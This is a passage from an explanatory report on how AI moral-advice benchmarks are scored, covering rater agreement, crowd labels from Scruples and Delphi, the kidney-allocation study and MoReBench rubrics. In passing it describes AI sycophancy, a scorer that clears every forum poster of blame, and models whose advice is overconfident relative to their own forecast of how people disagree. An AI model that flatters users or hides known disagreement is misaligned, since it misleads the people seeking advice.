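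The lowest figure, an alpha of −0.032, comes from *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed ratings of 400 moral rules of thumb, each rated by 50 crowd workers. That is no better than chance, but it does not show that people have no shared morality, because the workers were estimating how many people would agree with each rule, not giving their own view. If most of the rules were popular, the ratings would also have varied little from rule to rule, which lowers alpha much as it lowers kappa.

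The eleven language models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested agreed with one another slightly more than people did, with alphas from 0.109 to 0.155 depending on the prompt. A panel of models could therefore overstate how much people agree on a question.

The response format also affects agreement. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, a model that sorted texts by their verdict reached a kappa of 0.35 to 0.45 with human annotators when there were five categories, and 0.79 to 0.90 when there were two. Agreement can change during a project too, so a figure from a pilot may not hold for the full study. *SQuARe* (2023) asked annotators whether replies to sensitive questions were acceptable, and alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.28 over successive rounds.

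### Keeping the disagreement

Many benchmark builders settle disagreements by majority vote. A dilemma that splits people 51 to 49 is then recorded as having one correct verdict, just like one that splits them 98 to 2. On the café letter, majority vote discards the judgments of the 70 people in 200 who would keep Daniel's secret, so a model that recommends secrecy scores zero, the same as a model that recommends something no rater would support.

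Researchers can measure how far raters agree when a dataset keeps their individual verdicts. *Scruples* (2020) preserves 626,714 judgments on 32,766 anecdotes from the "Am I the Asshole" forum. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) does the same for 22,451 newer posts, each with a consensus level from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity). Agreement is still hard to estimate when a case has few verdicts. The median anecdote in *Scruples* has eight, and a 6–2 split among eight people is compatible with support anywhere from about 41% to 93% in the wider population.

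Public votes may also be less informative than the same number of independent judgments. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge dilemmas from the same forum, then showed some of them how its users had split. Those who saw the split changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw no votes. Seeing the split also made some people more confident, even though they were given no arguments. Forum users can read earlier comments before they vote, so their votes may partly reflect earlier ones. A team that collects its own ratings should hide the running totals from raters.

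Researchers can also look for patterns in who disagrees. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for moral content, such as care or betrayal. An ordinary classifier predicts the same labels for every annotator. Ren and colleagues added a layer that adjusts the prediction for each one. Accuracy in predicting individual annotators' labels, measured by the F1 score, rose from 62.6 to 72.8 out of 100.

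Random errors would not be predictable in this way, so some of the disagreement must be systematic. The systematic part may not all reflect moral differences. A simpler version of the layer, which learned only how readily each annotator used each label, already raised the score to 66.8. An annotator who seldom applies the label "betrayal" may tolerate disloyalty more than most, or may just have read the instructions strictly.

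Lo and colleagues grouped their annotators by answers to a questionnaire about moral values. The 16 people in one group put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity than the 41 in the other. Both groups gave comments about celebrities the same average unacceptability rating, 2.03 on a four-point scale. But the smaller group was harsher on comments about Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and milder on those about the singer Lizzo (2.59 against 2.72). The researchers found no significant link between these values and age or gender, so balancing a panel by age and gender would not have balanced its moral values.

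The makeup of a panel can change the average score. Suppose people who put loyalty first give "tell her" a 3 and everyone else gives it a 6. The same advice would average 5.1 from a panel with 30% loyalists and 3.9 from one with 70%. A team can guard against this by asking raters about their values and reporting each group's scores separately. It can also have each rater score a few answers twice, some days apart. If raters often contradict their earlier scores, much of the disagreement between them is noise.

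### Inattentive raters and raters who use chatbots

Careless answers add noise too, and most studies try to remove them with attention checks. Of the 363 people who agreed to take part in the study by Aharoni and colleagues, 64 did not finish and another 13 failed a check, which left 286. One person failed a question about the colours of the American flag, one failed an instruction to select "Slightly", and eleven failed a question about what had happened in the previous scenario. Questions about the dilemma itself seem to be much better for finding people who haven't read it.

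Some raters now give their questions to a chatbot, which can usually answer them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded participants' keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted an answer to every open question, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, which supplied raters for several of the advice studies, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had actually used AI.

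The usual filter for people who finish too quickly would have missed most of the participants flagged for suspected AI use, who took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest. A multiple-choice comprehension question worked better. Of the flagged participants, 67.4% got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Leading chatbots answered it correctly when Xu and Malkin tried it, so perhaps the flagged participants used AI for the written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced suspected AI use, but 29.4% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question.

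It is unclear how many people use AI to choose between two pieces of advice, since clicking a button takes less effort than writing an answer, but even a modest number could distort a close comparison. Suppose human raters are evenly divided between a model's advice and a columnist's, and chatbots pick the model's 80% of the time. The model's advice would win 52.4% of all choices if chatbots supplied 8% of them, and 75% if chatbots supplied 83.7%.

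Such raters might also raise the agreement statistics. The written answers that Xu and Malkin flagged were more similar in meaning than the rest (an average similarity of 0.535 against 0.347), and ratings from one popular chatbot would probably be more alike too. A team should therefore be suspicious if an online panel agrees unusually well about a divisive letter. It can ask raters to explain some of their ratings in a sentence or two and record whether they type or paste the explanation. Xu and Malkin also recommend telling participants plainly whether they may use AI and asking afterwards whether they did, although none of the people they flagged on Prolific admitted using it.

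## Scoring models by agreement with crowd judgments

Paying people to rate every new model's answers is slow and expensive. Many researchers instead collect human verdicts once, store them as labels, and score each model by how often its verdicts match them. Testing another model then costs very little, but the scores depend on how the researchers chose the cases and turned people's opinions into labels.

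### From case to label to score

Lourie, Le Bras and Choi built *Scruples* from posts on the forum "Am I the Asshole". Commenters vote with initials, such as YTA ("you're the asshole") and NTA ("not the asshole"). A program found these initials in the comments and counted the votes in five categories: the poster is wrong, the other person is, everybody is, nobody is, or the reader needs more information. It counted only direct replies to the post, which makes the votes somewhat more independent. Posters sometimes rewrite their story after reading the comments, so the researchers used the original text, which a forum bot preserves. The verdict with the most votes became the label. In one post, the writer shut the door on a salesperson before he could speak. All seven voters blamed the salesperson, so the label is "other".

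The model reads a post and predicts the verdict. Its score means little without a baseline. In the development data, 54.4% of votes blamed the other person and 8.9% blamed nobody, so a program that cleared every poster of wrongdoing would agree with 63.3% of the votes. Such a program would also be completely sycophantic, so a team that uses this forum should report how often a model wrongly clears posters as well as how often it agrees with the crowd.

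In ETHICS (2021), Hendrycks and colleagues avoided much of the disagreement over labels by choosing easier cases. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, describe it as a partly crowdsourced set of "clear cut" scenarios, each labeled "ethical" or "unethical" according to one of five schools of ethical thought. Labels for clear cases are reliable, but people seldom ask for advice about such cases.

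In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined ETHICS, part of *Scruples* and three other datasets into a collection of 1.7 million judgments, then trained a language model called Delphi to predict them. Delphi answers that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save a child is OK, and that killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On examples it had not seen, it predicted what the researchers call the correct judgment 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model.

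A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the crowd's label. Delphi was trained on examples from the same collection as the test examples, and GPT-3 was not, so some of Delphi's lead probably reflects familiarity with how these crowds label things. A label could also rest on the agreement of only two people. *A Word on Machine Ethics*, an earlier critique by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), reports that three crowd workers judged whether each written judgment was plausible, and the majority view became the reference answer.

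Jiang and colleagues published a journal version in 2025, but researchers now mostly test general-purpose chatbots, which were not specially trained on a benchmark's labels. Some newer studies compare the distribution of a model's answers with the distribution of people's answers, but most of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed still scored verdicts against a reference answer.

### Correlation and error

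When people rate acts on a scale instead of voting, researchers often score a model by the correlation between its ratings and the people's averages. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It ignores whether the numbers are the same. Suppose the scale runs from 1 (very wrong) to 9 (very good):

| Act | People's average | Model's rating | Error |
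|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| E | 7 | 9 | 2 |

Each of the model's ratings is twice the people's average, minus 5, so the correlation is a perfect 1.00. The mean absolute error is (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) / 5 = 1.2 points. People think act A is moderately wrong, but the model gives it the worst possible rating, so someone who asked this model about a small lapse would get an exaggerated view of how wrong it was.

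A model can also reach a high correlation easily when the acts are very different. Suppose people rate three bad acts 1, 2 and 3, and three good acts 7, 8 and 9. A model rates the same bad acts 3, 2 and 1, and the good ones 9, 8 and 7. It reverses the order within each group, yet the correlation is 0.86, because nearly all the variation is between good acts and bad ones. Advice usually concerns choices that are much closer together than these good and bad acts.

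Both problems affect how to read a well-known result. In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with those of human participants. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder and colleagues, 2025) gives the correlation as .95. The scenarios included both moral and immoral acts, and the immoral ones ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. A model could therefore score well by separating the obviously good acts from the obviously bad ones.

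Matthew Grizzard and colleagues also checked the errors when they compared predictions by GPT-4o and the older text-davinci-003 with average ratings from 940 people, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The comparison covered 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60. The models tended to rate good and neutral situations as better than people did, and bad ones as worse, much like the model in the first table.

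The models also used few distinct scores. Across all 60 situations, one model used nine different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages had 57 different values. Some of this difference is expected, since an average over many people can fall anywhere between two whole numbers, while a single answer is usually a round number. But the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

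Giving two situations the same score is harder to correct than exaggeration, because no formula can separate them afterwards. Adding 5 to each of the model's exaggerated ratings in the first table and halving the result gives the human averages exactly. A team should therefore report the mean error and the number of distinct scores next to any correlation, and say whether it rescaled the model's ratings first.

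Agreement can also be measured as a distance. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with people on the nine preferences in the driverless-car dilemmas by squaring the difference on each preference, adding the squares and taking the square root. The closest model, a GPT-4 version from January 2024, was at a distance of 0.6, equivalent to missing by 0.2 on every preference (√(9 × 0.04) = 0.6). The newer GPT-4o and o1 models were mostly at 0.9 to 1.0, equivalent to missing by about 0.3 on each. Newer models were therefore not always closer to the human average, although Oh and Demberg's results on trivial format changes are a reason to be careful with gaps of this size.

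### Who gets the kidney?

A model can match the crowd on each consideration separately and still combine them differently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on pairs of imaginary patients who both needed the only available kidney, and compared the models' choices with those people had made in earlier studies. Hosseini's team presented the paper in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

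When two patients differed in only one trait, the models usually agreed with most people in favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They agreed less about dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, favoured the one with fewer.

The researchers then used eight patient profiles that combined age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no major problems or skin cancer in remission). They collected 289 people's choices between every possible pair of profiles and ran each model 30 times. All the models agreed with people on the two strongest and two weakest candidates. Among the other four, people generally put age ahead of drinking, but they sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while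 Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

This is called a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. An adviser who treated the café letter this way might put savings first and never consider the promise, however small the sum. A benchmark of single-trait pairs would not have revealed the problem.

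The models did worst where people disagreed. When one transplant patient was better on every trait, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. In cases designed to divide people, most models often chose the patient the majority rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and the hours the patient would work afterwards, and less to waiting time and obesity.

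The models' choices also varied less than people's. Across the 14 pairs in the first experiment, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the models. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, people used it fairly evenly across the cases, while the models rarely used it. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall.

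Dickerson and colleagues compare many people with one model asked many times, which may seem unfair because one person asked 60 times would presumably be consistent too. They reply that they are not treating the model as a population. A hospital might use one model for all its cases, so it matters whether that model's answers reflect how people judge them. This is a good reason to care about the difference, but it doesn't mean a model should vary its verdict to match the crowd. If 35% of people would keep Daniel's secret, a chatbot that recommended secrecy to a random 35% of those who sent the café letter would match the crowd perfectly, but the advice each writer got would depend on chance. Telling every writer that the question is close would be more useful.

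Human indecision is not always a sign of moral insight. In an interview for Fetzer (2026), Hosseini suggests that people in *Who gets the kidney?* may flip the coin because they don't want responsibility for the outcome. The study's participants were mostly from Western countries and had no specified medical training, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested.

The last experiment shows that agreement can reveal little about moral competence. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on ten further decisions by each person. The best, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% agreement. A decision tree reached 77.6%, though it is just a chain of yes/no questions about the patients' traits and contains no information about what a kidney is. When the coin flip was available, the fine-tuned models learned to use it, but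 more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

### Predicting how people split

*Scruples* offers a way to score a model on disagreement without asking it to act at random. The model predicts what share of people will give each verdict, and researchers compare its forecast with the votes. They can use total variation distance, which for two verdicts is simply the gap between the forecast share and the real one. They can also use cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily:

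cross-entropy = −(real share for "tell" × ln forecast for "tell" + real share for "keep quiet" × ln forecast for "keep quiet")

For the café letter, where 65% of raters would tell the sister, three forecasts would score as follows. Lower is better for both measures.

| Forecast for "tell her" | Match with the majority label | Total variation distance | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Yes | 0 | 0.65 |
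| 95% | Yes | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| 45% | No | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Scoring against a single label gives full marks to the model that expects near-unanimity and none to the model that expects a close vote, although the second forecast is closer to the actual split. Even the perfect forecast has a cross-entropy of 0.65, because nobody can predict each person's vote just from knowing how the population splits. Lourie, Le Bras and Choi therefore estimate the best score any model could achieve on their data, so that a model's errors can be distinguished from variation that no model could predict.

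They also distinguish between a 50% forecast that means people are evenly divided and one that means they nearly all agree, but on which verdict is uncertain. Their modified model gives each verdict a positive number, and the forecast for a verdict is its number's share of the total. Outputs of 50 and 50 are a confident prediction of an even split. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same forecast but mean that the vote is probably lopsided in one direction or the other.

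Language models can predict how much people's moral judgments vary if researchers ask them to. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of 144 moral scenarios by 727 Americans, and survey answers from 32 countries on 38 moral beliefs about family and gender roles. Asking a model directly for the standard deviation of people's answers, or for the share who would choose each response, matched the spread of human answers better than common methods such as asking the same question repeatedly. The models were relatively good at predicting how much people would differ but poor at estimating their own errors.

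Models may therefore have information about human disagreement that they leave out when asked for a choice, even though their answers in the kidney study fell in a narrow range. A team could test this by asking for advice in one conversation and for a forecast of how people would split in another. If a model predicts a 65–35 split on the café letter but advises the writer as though nobody could disagree, its advice is overconfident by its own estimate.

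The scenarios also have to make sense to people. Schröder and colleagues reworded some of the 2023 scenarios and found that models matched people less well on the new versions. Dillion and colleagues object that one of the new versions read "Person X rescued a tree from an injured kitten". They asked people how confusing each scenario was, and models agreed with people more on the clearer ones. A benchmark builder could ask the same question to remove confusing scenarios before testing any models.

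### The dispute over Delphi

All these scores measure how well a model predicts opinion. The dispute over Delphi was mainly about whether that is the right goal.

Talat and colleagues argue that averaging moral opinions cannot produce a moral norm. They compare it with a famous contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was very close. The ox could be weighed to check the answer, but moral questions have no such check, so they consider averaging moral opinions a category error. They also point out that most people in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma, which a model trained on crowd judgments could learn and repeat. Slavery once had wide public support too, and societies changed their minds through argument, which averaging leaves out.

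A survey result also differs from advice because it describes the raters rather than recommending an action. "You should tell your sister" follows from "Most raters would tell the sister" only if the writer ought to do what most raters think. Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi turns people's views into advice every time it answers a question, even though its developers describe it as a model of those views.

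Talat and colleagues also object that the raters are unrepresentative. Where the source datasets give demographic details, the annotators are overwhelmingly white and American, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. In *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022) found that Delphi tends to mirror the moral principles of the demographic groups that annotated its training data. A more balanced panel would help, but Talat and colleagues warn that demographic diversity is an imperfect guide to diversity of moral views.

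They also object that the cases are too short. One reads "stealing money if you are bored", without specifying who is stealing or from whom. The café letter, cut to that length, might become "telling your sister a friend's secret", which leaves out the savings, the theft and the three honest years. Some items aren't moral questions. For example, Delphi answers "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is sensible health advice.

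Jiang and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed deriving moral principles from the bottom up, starting with people's judgments about particular cases. Twenty years later he added top-down constraints, so that people might reject a widely held belief because it conflicts with a theory of justice, or revise the theory because it conflicts with a judgment they won't give up. He called this process reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a first step in the bottom-up part of it. They acknowledge Delphi's biases and inconsistencies, but argue that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences, such as screening job applications, too quickly and on too large a scale for regulation and human supervision to catch every harm.

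The revised Delphi paper also responds to critics with a section on possible counterarguments, a test of Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and an appendix on the annotators' demographics. In addition, the team added a philosopher, Regina Rini. The public demonstration carried a warning not to use its output as advice for humans.

By appealing to Rawls, Delphi's developers answer the charge that they think the majority is always right. The appeal does less to support the 92.8% score, which measures only agreement with the crowd, so a model gets no credit for rejecting a popular mistake. Rawls also began with the considered judgments of competent judges, people who know the relevant facts and have thought about the case carefully, and a crowd worker looking at a six-word phrase is a poor substitute for them. If the aim is to describe opinion, Delphi could output "most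 of these raters would call this wrong" instead of "It's wrong".

The critics' argument also has a gap. They hold that prejudice against Roma is wrong even where most people share it, so they accept that a majority can be mistaken. But if there is a right answer, people's opinions might still be evidence of it, even though nobody can measure it directly.

### When a majority is evidence

The classic argument for trusting majorities is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, each judge has the same probability p of finding it, and the judges make their mistakes independently. The probability that most of three judges are right is

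p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges each independently have a probability p of 0.6 of being right, their majority is right 65% of the time, only slightly more often than a single judge. With 101 judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if p is 0.4, the majority of 101 judges is right only about 2% of the time, because a large crowd will almost always choose the more common answer, even when it is wrong. A panel of three, like Delphi's, adds little on hard questions. On easy ones, where p might be 0.9, it raises accuracy from 90% to 97%.

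A majority judgment is good evidence when people understand the case, have no stake in the answer, and don't all share the same bias. Most people know from experience what it is like to have someone break a confidence, so their agreement that doing so needs a good reason is some evidence that it does. Agreement is very weak evidence when people are judging a group they have never met and have heard insulted since childhood. A thousand people who picked up a prejudice from the same source provide hardly more evidence than one. This problem also affects the votes of forum users who have read one another's comments, though less severely.

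Majority opinion can also help to make an answer right. Whether it is rude to close the door on a salesperson depends partly on what people in that place consider rude. In the café letter, what Daniel could reasonably expect when he spoke in confidence depends partly on how people around him understand a promise to keep a secret. If nearly everyone thinks such a promise excludes cases where a relative might lose her savings, the writer never promised to stay silent about that. A local survey is better evidence of how people understand these promises than a philosopher's argument.

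The vote is much weaker evidence about whether the sister's interest outweighs a promise that does apply. The 130 people who favour telling her provide some evidence that it does, but only if they are more likely than not to weigh such things well, and a 65–35 split doesn't prove that they are. A team could strengthen the evidence by showing raters the best arguments on each side and asking again, and by asking people who have been in Daniel's position. If the majority disappears, the original vote probably reflected a quick reaction or a failure to imagine his side.

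### What fair representation can justify

A vote can also justify a decision without showing that it is correct. People who lose an election usually accept the result because everyone had an equal say. Someone could defend crowd labels the same way. A chatbot that advises millions of people will probably favor one side on contested questions, and a fair sample of the public seems to have a better claim to choose that side than a few employees at the company that built it.

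Existing crowd labels fall well short of this standard. People who vote in an election know what they are deciding, can argue about it beforehand, and can reverse the decision later. The seven commenters who blamed the salesperson did not know their votes would be used to test machine ethics. Talat and colleagues call a moral model built from such judgments "populism without democracy". A representative sample would fix only part of the problem, because the people affected would still need a way to challenge the result, and minorities would need protection from it.

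Even a fair vote has more authority over some questions than others. A transplant service deciding who gets each kidney needs a common rule that patients can accept as fair even if they don't get one. Public opinion has a strong claim to influence that rule. The café writer's decision is her own and doesn't need a common rule. The 130 raters have no authority to decide for her, though she should consider the claims of her sister and Daniel.

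In personal advice, fair representation is a better reason to include considerations than to impose a verdict. If 35% of a representative sample would put keeping Daniel's confidence first, a reply that never mentions the promise ignores something many of its readers care about. Researchers can check whether a reply mentions the promise without deciding who is right.

### Scoring against a range of answers

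For a contested case, the reference answer can be a set of acceptable verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues recommend a shift from ground truth towards reasonableness and consistency, although only ten of the 69 papers they surveyed assessed whether verdicts were reasonable. Suppose the 200 raters of the café letter choose among five courses of action, and the team accepts any that at least 10% of them support:

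| Verdict | Raters | Matches "tell her" | Within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her now | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| Give Daniel a deadline, then tell her | 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Press Daniel to tell her, but otherwise stay out of it | 45 | No | Yes |
| Say nothing | 25 | No | Yes |
| Tell her and warn the rest of the town | 0 | No | No |

The range no longer penalises a model for siding with a sizeable minority, but it makes the test much easier. A program that picked one of the five at random would pass 80% of the time. With kappa's correction for chance, a model that passed 90% of such cases would score (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50.

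The 10% threshold still measures popularity. It would admit a cruel verdict that most people in a prejudiced population support, and exclude a thoughtful one that only 3% have considered. The team therefore needs to check separately whether someone could defend the verdict to everyone it affects, without relying on false claims or treating anyone as counting for less. This is a moral judgment, and hiding it behind a percentage doesn't make the benchmark more neutral. Publishing the reasons for each exclusion at least lets other people object.

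The range of acceptable answers should sometimes include a request for more information. Only 2.1% of votes in the *Scruples* development set were for "more information", so that label will rarely win under majority voting, even where a good adviser would ask for more details.

Finally, the team should report clear and contested cases separately. Suppose a model matches the crowd on 95% of the cases where nearly everyone agrees, and on 55% of the rest. If four-fifths of the benchmark is clear, the overall score is 87%, which is almost no guide to how the model handles the letters that people actually need help with. On clear cases, a single label is reasonable, and a model that fails many of them has a serious problem. On contested cases, the team can score the verdict against the range and record separately whether the reply mentioned that thoughtful people disagree.

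## Using expert reviewers, rubrics and model judges

The majority opinion of casual raters is weak evidence about a hard moral question, so some researchers ask specialists to judge the answers instead. So that specialists don't have to judge every answer, researchers have them list what a good answer should contain, then use a language model to check thousands of answers against that list.

### Who counts as an expert

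Members of several professions could reasonably judge replies to the café letter. Moral philosophers spend their careers testing arguments and drawing distinctions. Clinical ethicists advise hospital staff on cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment, so they are used to making recommendations that people can act on the same day. Clergy know what their tradition's teachings require, which matters a great deal to a letter writer who belongs to it. Counsellors know how people tend to respond to advice. If a panel mixes professions, as in the Ethicist pilot, whose 17 experts included academics and clergy, its average rating combines judgments about rather different things.

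Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, discuss the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that moral philosophers have a special claim to expertise. Singer argues that someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has plenty of time to gather information and think, should reach a well-founded conclusion more often than someone with neither advantage. His argument assumes only that moral judgment improves with knowledge and time, as most kinds of judgment do, and not that philosophers behave better than other people.

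Schuster and Kilov doubt that this tells anyone whom to defer to. Philosophers disagree about cases, principles and the nature of morality, and so do religious leaders, social critics and policymakers. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but moral questions have no such check, so nobody can tell from their records which of two ethicists is better.

MedEthEx, an early program that gave advice on medical ethics, learned from a single ethicist. She worked through cases that a doctor might face. For each possible response, she scored how strongly four duties applied (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just), then said which response was right. The program looked for a rule that explained all her verdicts and applied it to new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its advice only predicted what one person would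 say. A benchmark that takes its ground truth from one ethicist has the same limitation.

Disagreement also limits how reliable expert verdicts can be. If a yes/no question has a right answer and 60% of ethicists say yes, an ethicist chosen at random has either a 60% or a 40% chance of being right, however good their training. Singer could still be correct that experts do better than other people overall, but one expert's verdict is weak evidence on the contested cases that people take to an adviser.

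Experts' skill at judging reasons is easier to use, because they can assess an answer's reasons without sharing its verdict. A team can check whether reviewers keep the two apart by asking for each reviewer's own verdict on a case before showing them any answers. If reviewers on each side score the other side's reasons two points lower than their own side's, the scores partly measure agreement with the verdict.

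### A panel of people who give advice at work

*When AI Gives Advice* used a looser standard for expert raters. The researchers recruited 161 people on Prolific who said they worked as teachers, therapists, personal trainers, career coaches, human resources staff or in similar jobs, and acknowledge that they may not technically be experts. The posts came from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, so a personal trainer may well have judged them better than a philosopher would.

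Each participant read two posts, each with four unlabelled answers, and rated how far they agreed with six statements about each answer, such as that it was likely to be effective or that it seemed more focused on pleasing the person than on being objective. They then ranked each post's four answers twice, first for overall effectiveness and then while imagining the person following the advice for several months. GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked about equally in the first ranking, and the models' lead over the Reddit comments grew in the second. With 161 people judging two posts each, every answer had about six raters, and nobody judged enough answers to develop a consistent standard. The second ranking was also a prediction that the researchers could not check.

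The researchers also asked the first panel to suggest one change that would improve each answer, and they used these suggestions in a second study. For 25 of the posts, a model wrote two revisions each of the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's answer, one by finding the gaps itself and one by following the panel's suggestions. A new panel of 49 people from the same kinds of jobs then ranked the four versions. The Reddit comments that the model had revised by itself ranked first for overall effectiveness, and those it had revised using the first panel's suggestions ranked last.

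This could mean that one professional's criticism is of little value to another, but length is at least as likely an explanation. The original Reddit comments averaged 113 words. The model's revisions averaged 317 words when it worked alone but only 120 when it followed the suggestions, because the researchers had told it to stay close to the original length in that condition. The 317-word revisions had far more room for useful content.

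### How philosophers wrote the MoReBench rubrics

An overall rating doesn't show what the expert liked or disliked. A rubric, or list of criteria, makes the standard visible before anyone reads an answer. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Zhu and Lazar later reanalysed, uses rubrics for 1,000 moral dilemmas. In 59% of the dilemmas a person needs advice, and in the rest an AI system has to decide what to do itself.

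Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, nearly two-thirds of whom had doctorates. One expert wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma, and a second reviewed them. Each criterion had to test one thing, have a clear yes or no answer, and not depend on a particular moral theory. It also had to be general enough that most good answers would meet it, whatever their line of argument.

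The experts gave each criterion a weight. A criterion gets +3 if an answer that fails to meet it is fundamentally flawed, and +1 if meeting it is a nice extra. Faults get negative weights, down to −3 for errors that make an answer harmful or deeply unethical. The finished rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, fewer than one in ten of which have negative weights.

The main results concern thinking traces, the working text that a reasoning model produces before its final answer. A model satisfies a criterion by meeting a positive one or avoiding a negative one. Across 14 models from 2025, the averages were:

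| Dimension | What its criteria check | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Does it find the relevant considerations and state its assumptions? | 52.7% |
| Clear process | Is the reasoning systematic and well supported? | 53.6% |
| Logical process | Does it explain how the considerations weigh against each other? | 47.9% |
| Helpful outcome | Does it clarify the options and what they would involve? | 50.1% |
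| Harmless outcome | Does it avoid illegal or harmful advice? | 81.1% |

(The text of the paper gives lower averages for some dimensions, including 41.5% for logical process, but these don't match its own model-by-model results.)

Many of the models' failures were ordinary omissions. In one dilemma, a chess academy's AI tutor has to decide whether to give students fewer hints two weeks before a championship. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect the students' dependence on hints with how they might play in the tournament. In another, about using AI in mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash left out the patients. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied only 32.3% of the helpfulness criteria, and the researchers found that it often proposed a balanced compromise in its traces without describing any steps.

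The high harmlessness score is less impressive than it looks, because a model can satisfy a negative criterion with a blank response. Both harmlessness criteria in the example rubric that the researchers publish in full are negative.

Scores for thinking traces also don't reliably indicate the quality of the advice users receive. For models such as Gemini, developers release only a summary of the trace, which may leave out points the model considered. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied 26.9% of the logical-process criteria, the lowest figure of all 14 models. But when Zhu and Lazar scored 13 models' written responses with the same rubrics and judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first. Teams evaluating advice should score the text that the advice seeker would read.

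Long answers have an advantage under any rubric because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Chiu and colleagues therefore also report a corrected score, which is a model's average score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of its texts in characters. This correction is so severe that a model averaging 2,000 characters would need a perfect score of 100 to tie with one that averaged 500 characters and scored 25.

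### Scoring the dry answer

A short rubric for the café letter shows how the points work. Under the rule that Chiu and colleagues describe, an answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the opposite. A formula that does this, with minus signs ignored, is

score = 100 × (weights of positive criteria met + weights of negative criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

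The dry answer recommended telling the sister because of the risk she was taking, and said that the promise to Daniel covered only gossip:

| Criterion | Weight | Dry answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the sister is risking most of her savings without knowing a relevant fact | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Considers what the writer owes Daniel because he confided in her | +3 | Met | 3 |
| Takes account of the repayment and the three honest years | +2 | Not met | 0 |
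| Suggests how to go about it, such as speaking to Daniel first | +2 | Not met | 0 |
| States as fact something about the promise that the letter doesn't say | −2 | Met | 0 |

The answer loses the last two points because the letter says only that Daniel spoke in confidence, not what the writer promised. Its score is 100 × 6/12 = 50.

The warm answer is harder to score. It leaves out the savings and the honest years, but it offers a plan and claims nothing about the promise, which earns 4 points. It never mentions what the writer owes Daniel, but it gives him until Sunday to tell the sister himself. A strict judge would decide that this doesn't meet the second criterion and score the answer 33, while a lenient judge would decide that it does and score it 58. Which answer wins therefore depends on how the judge reads that criterion.

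### What a rubric builds in

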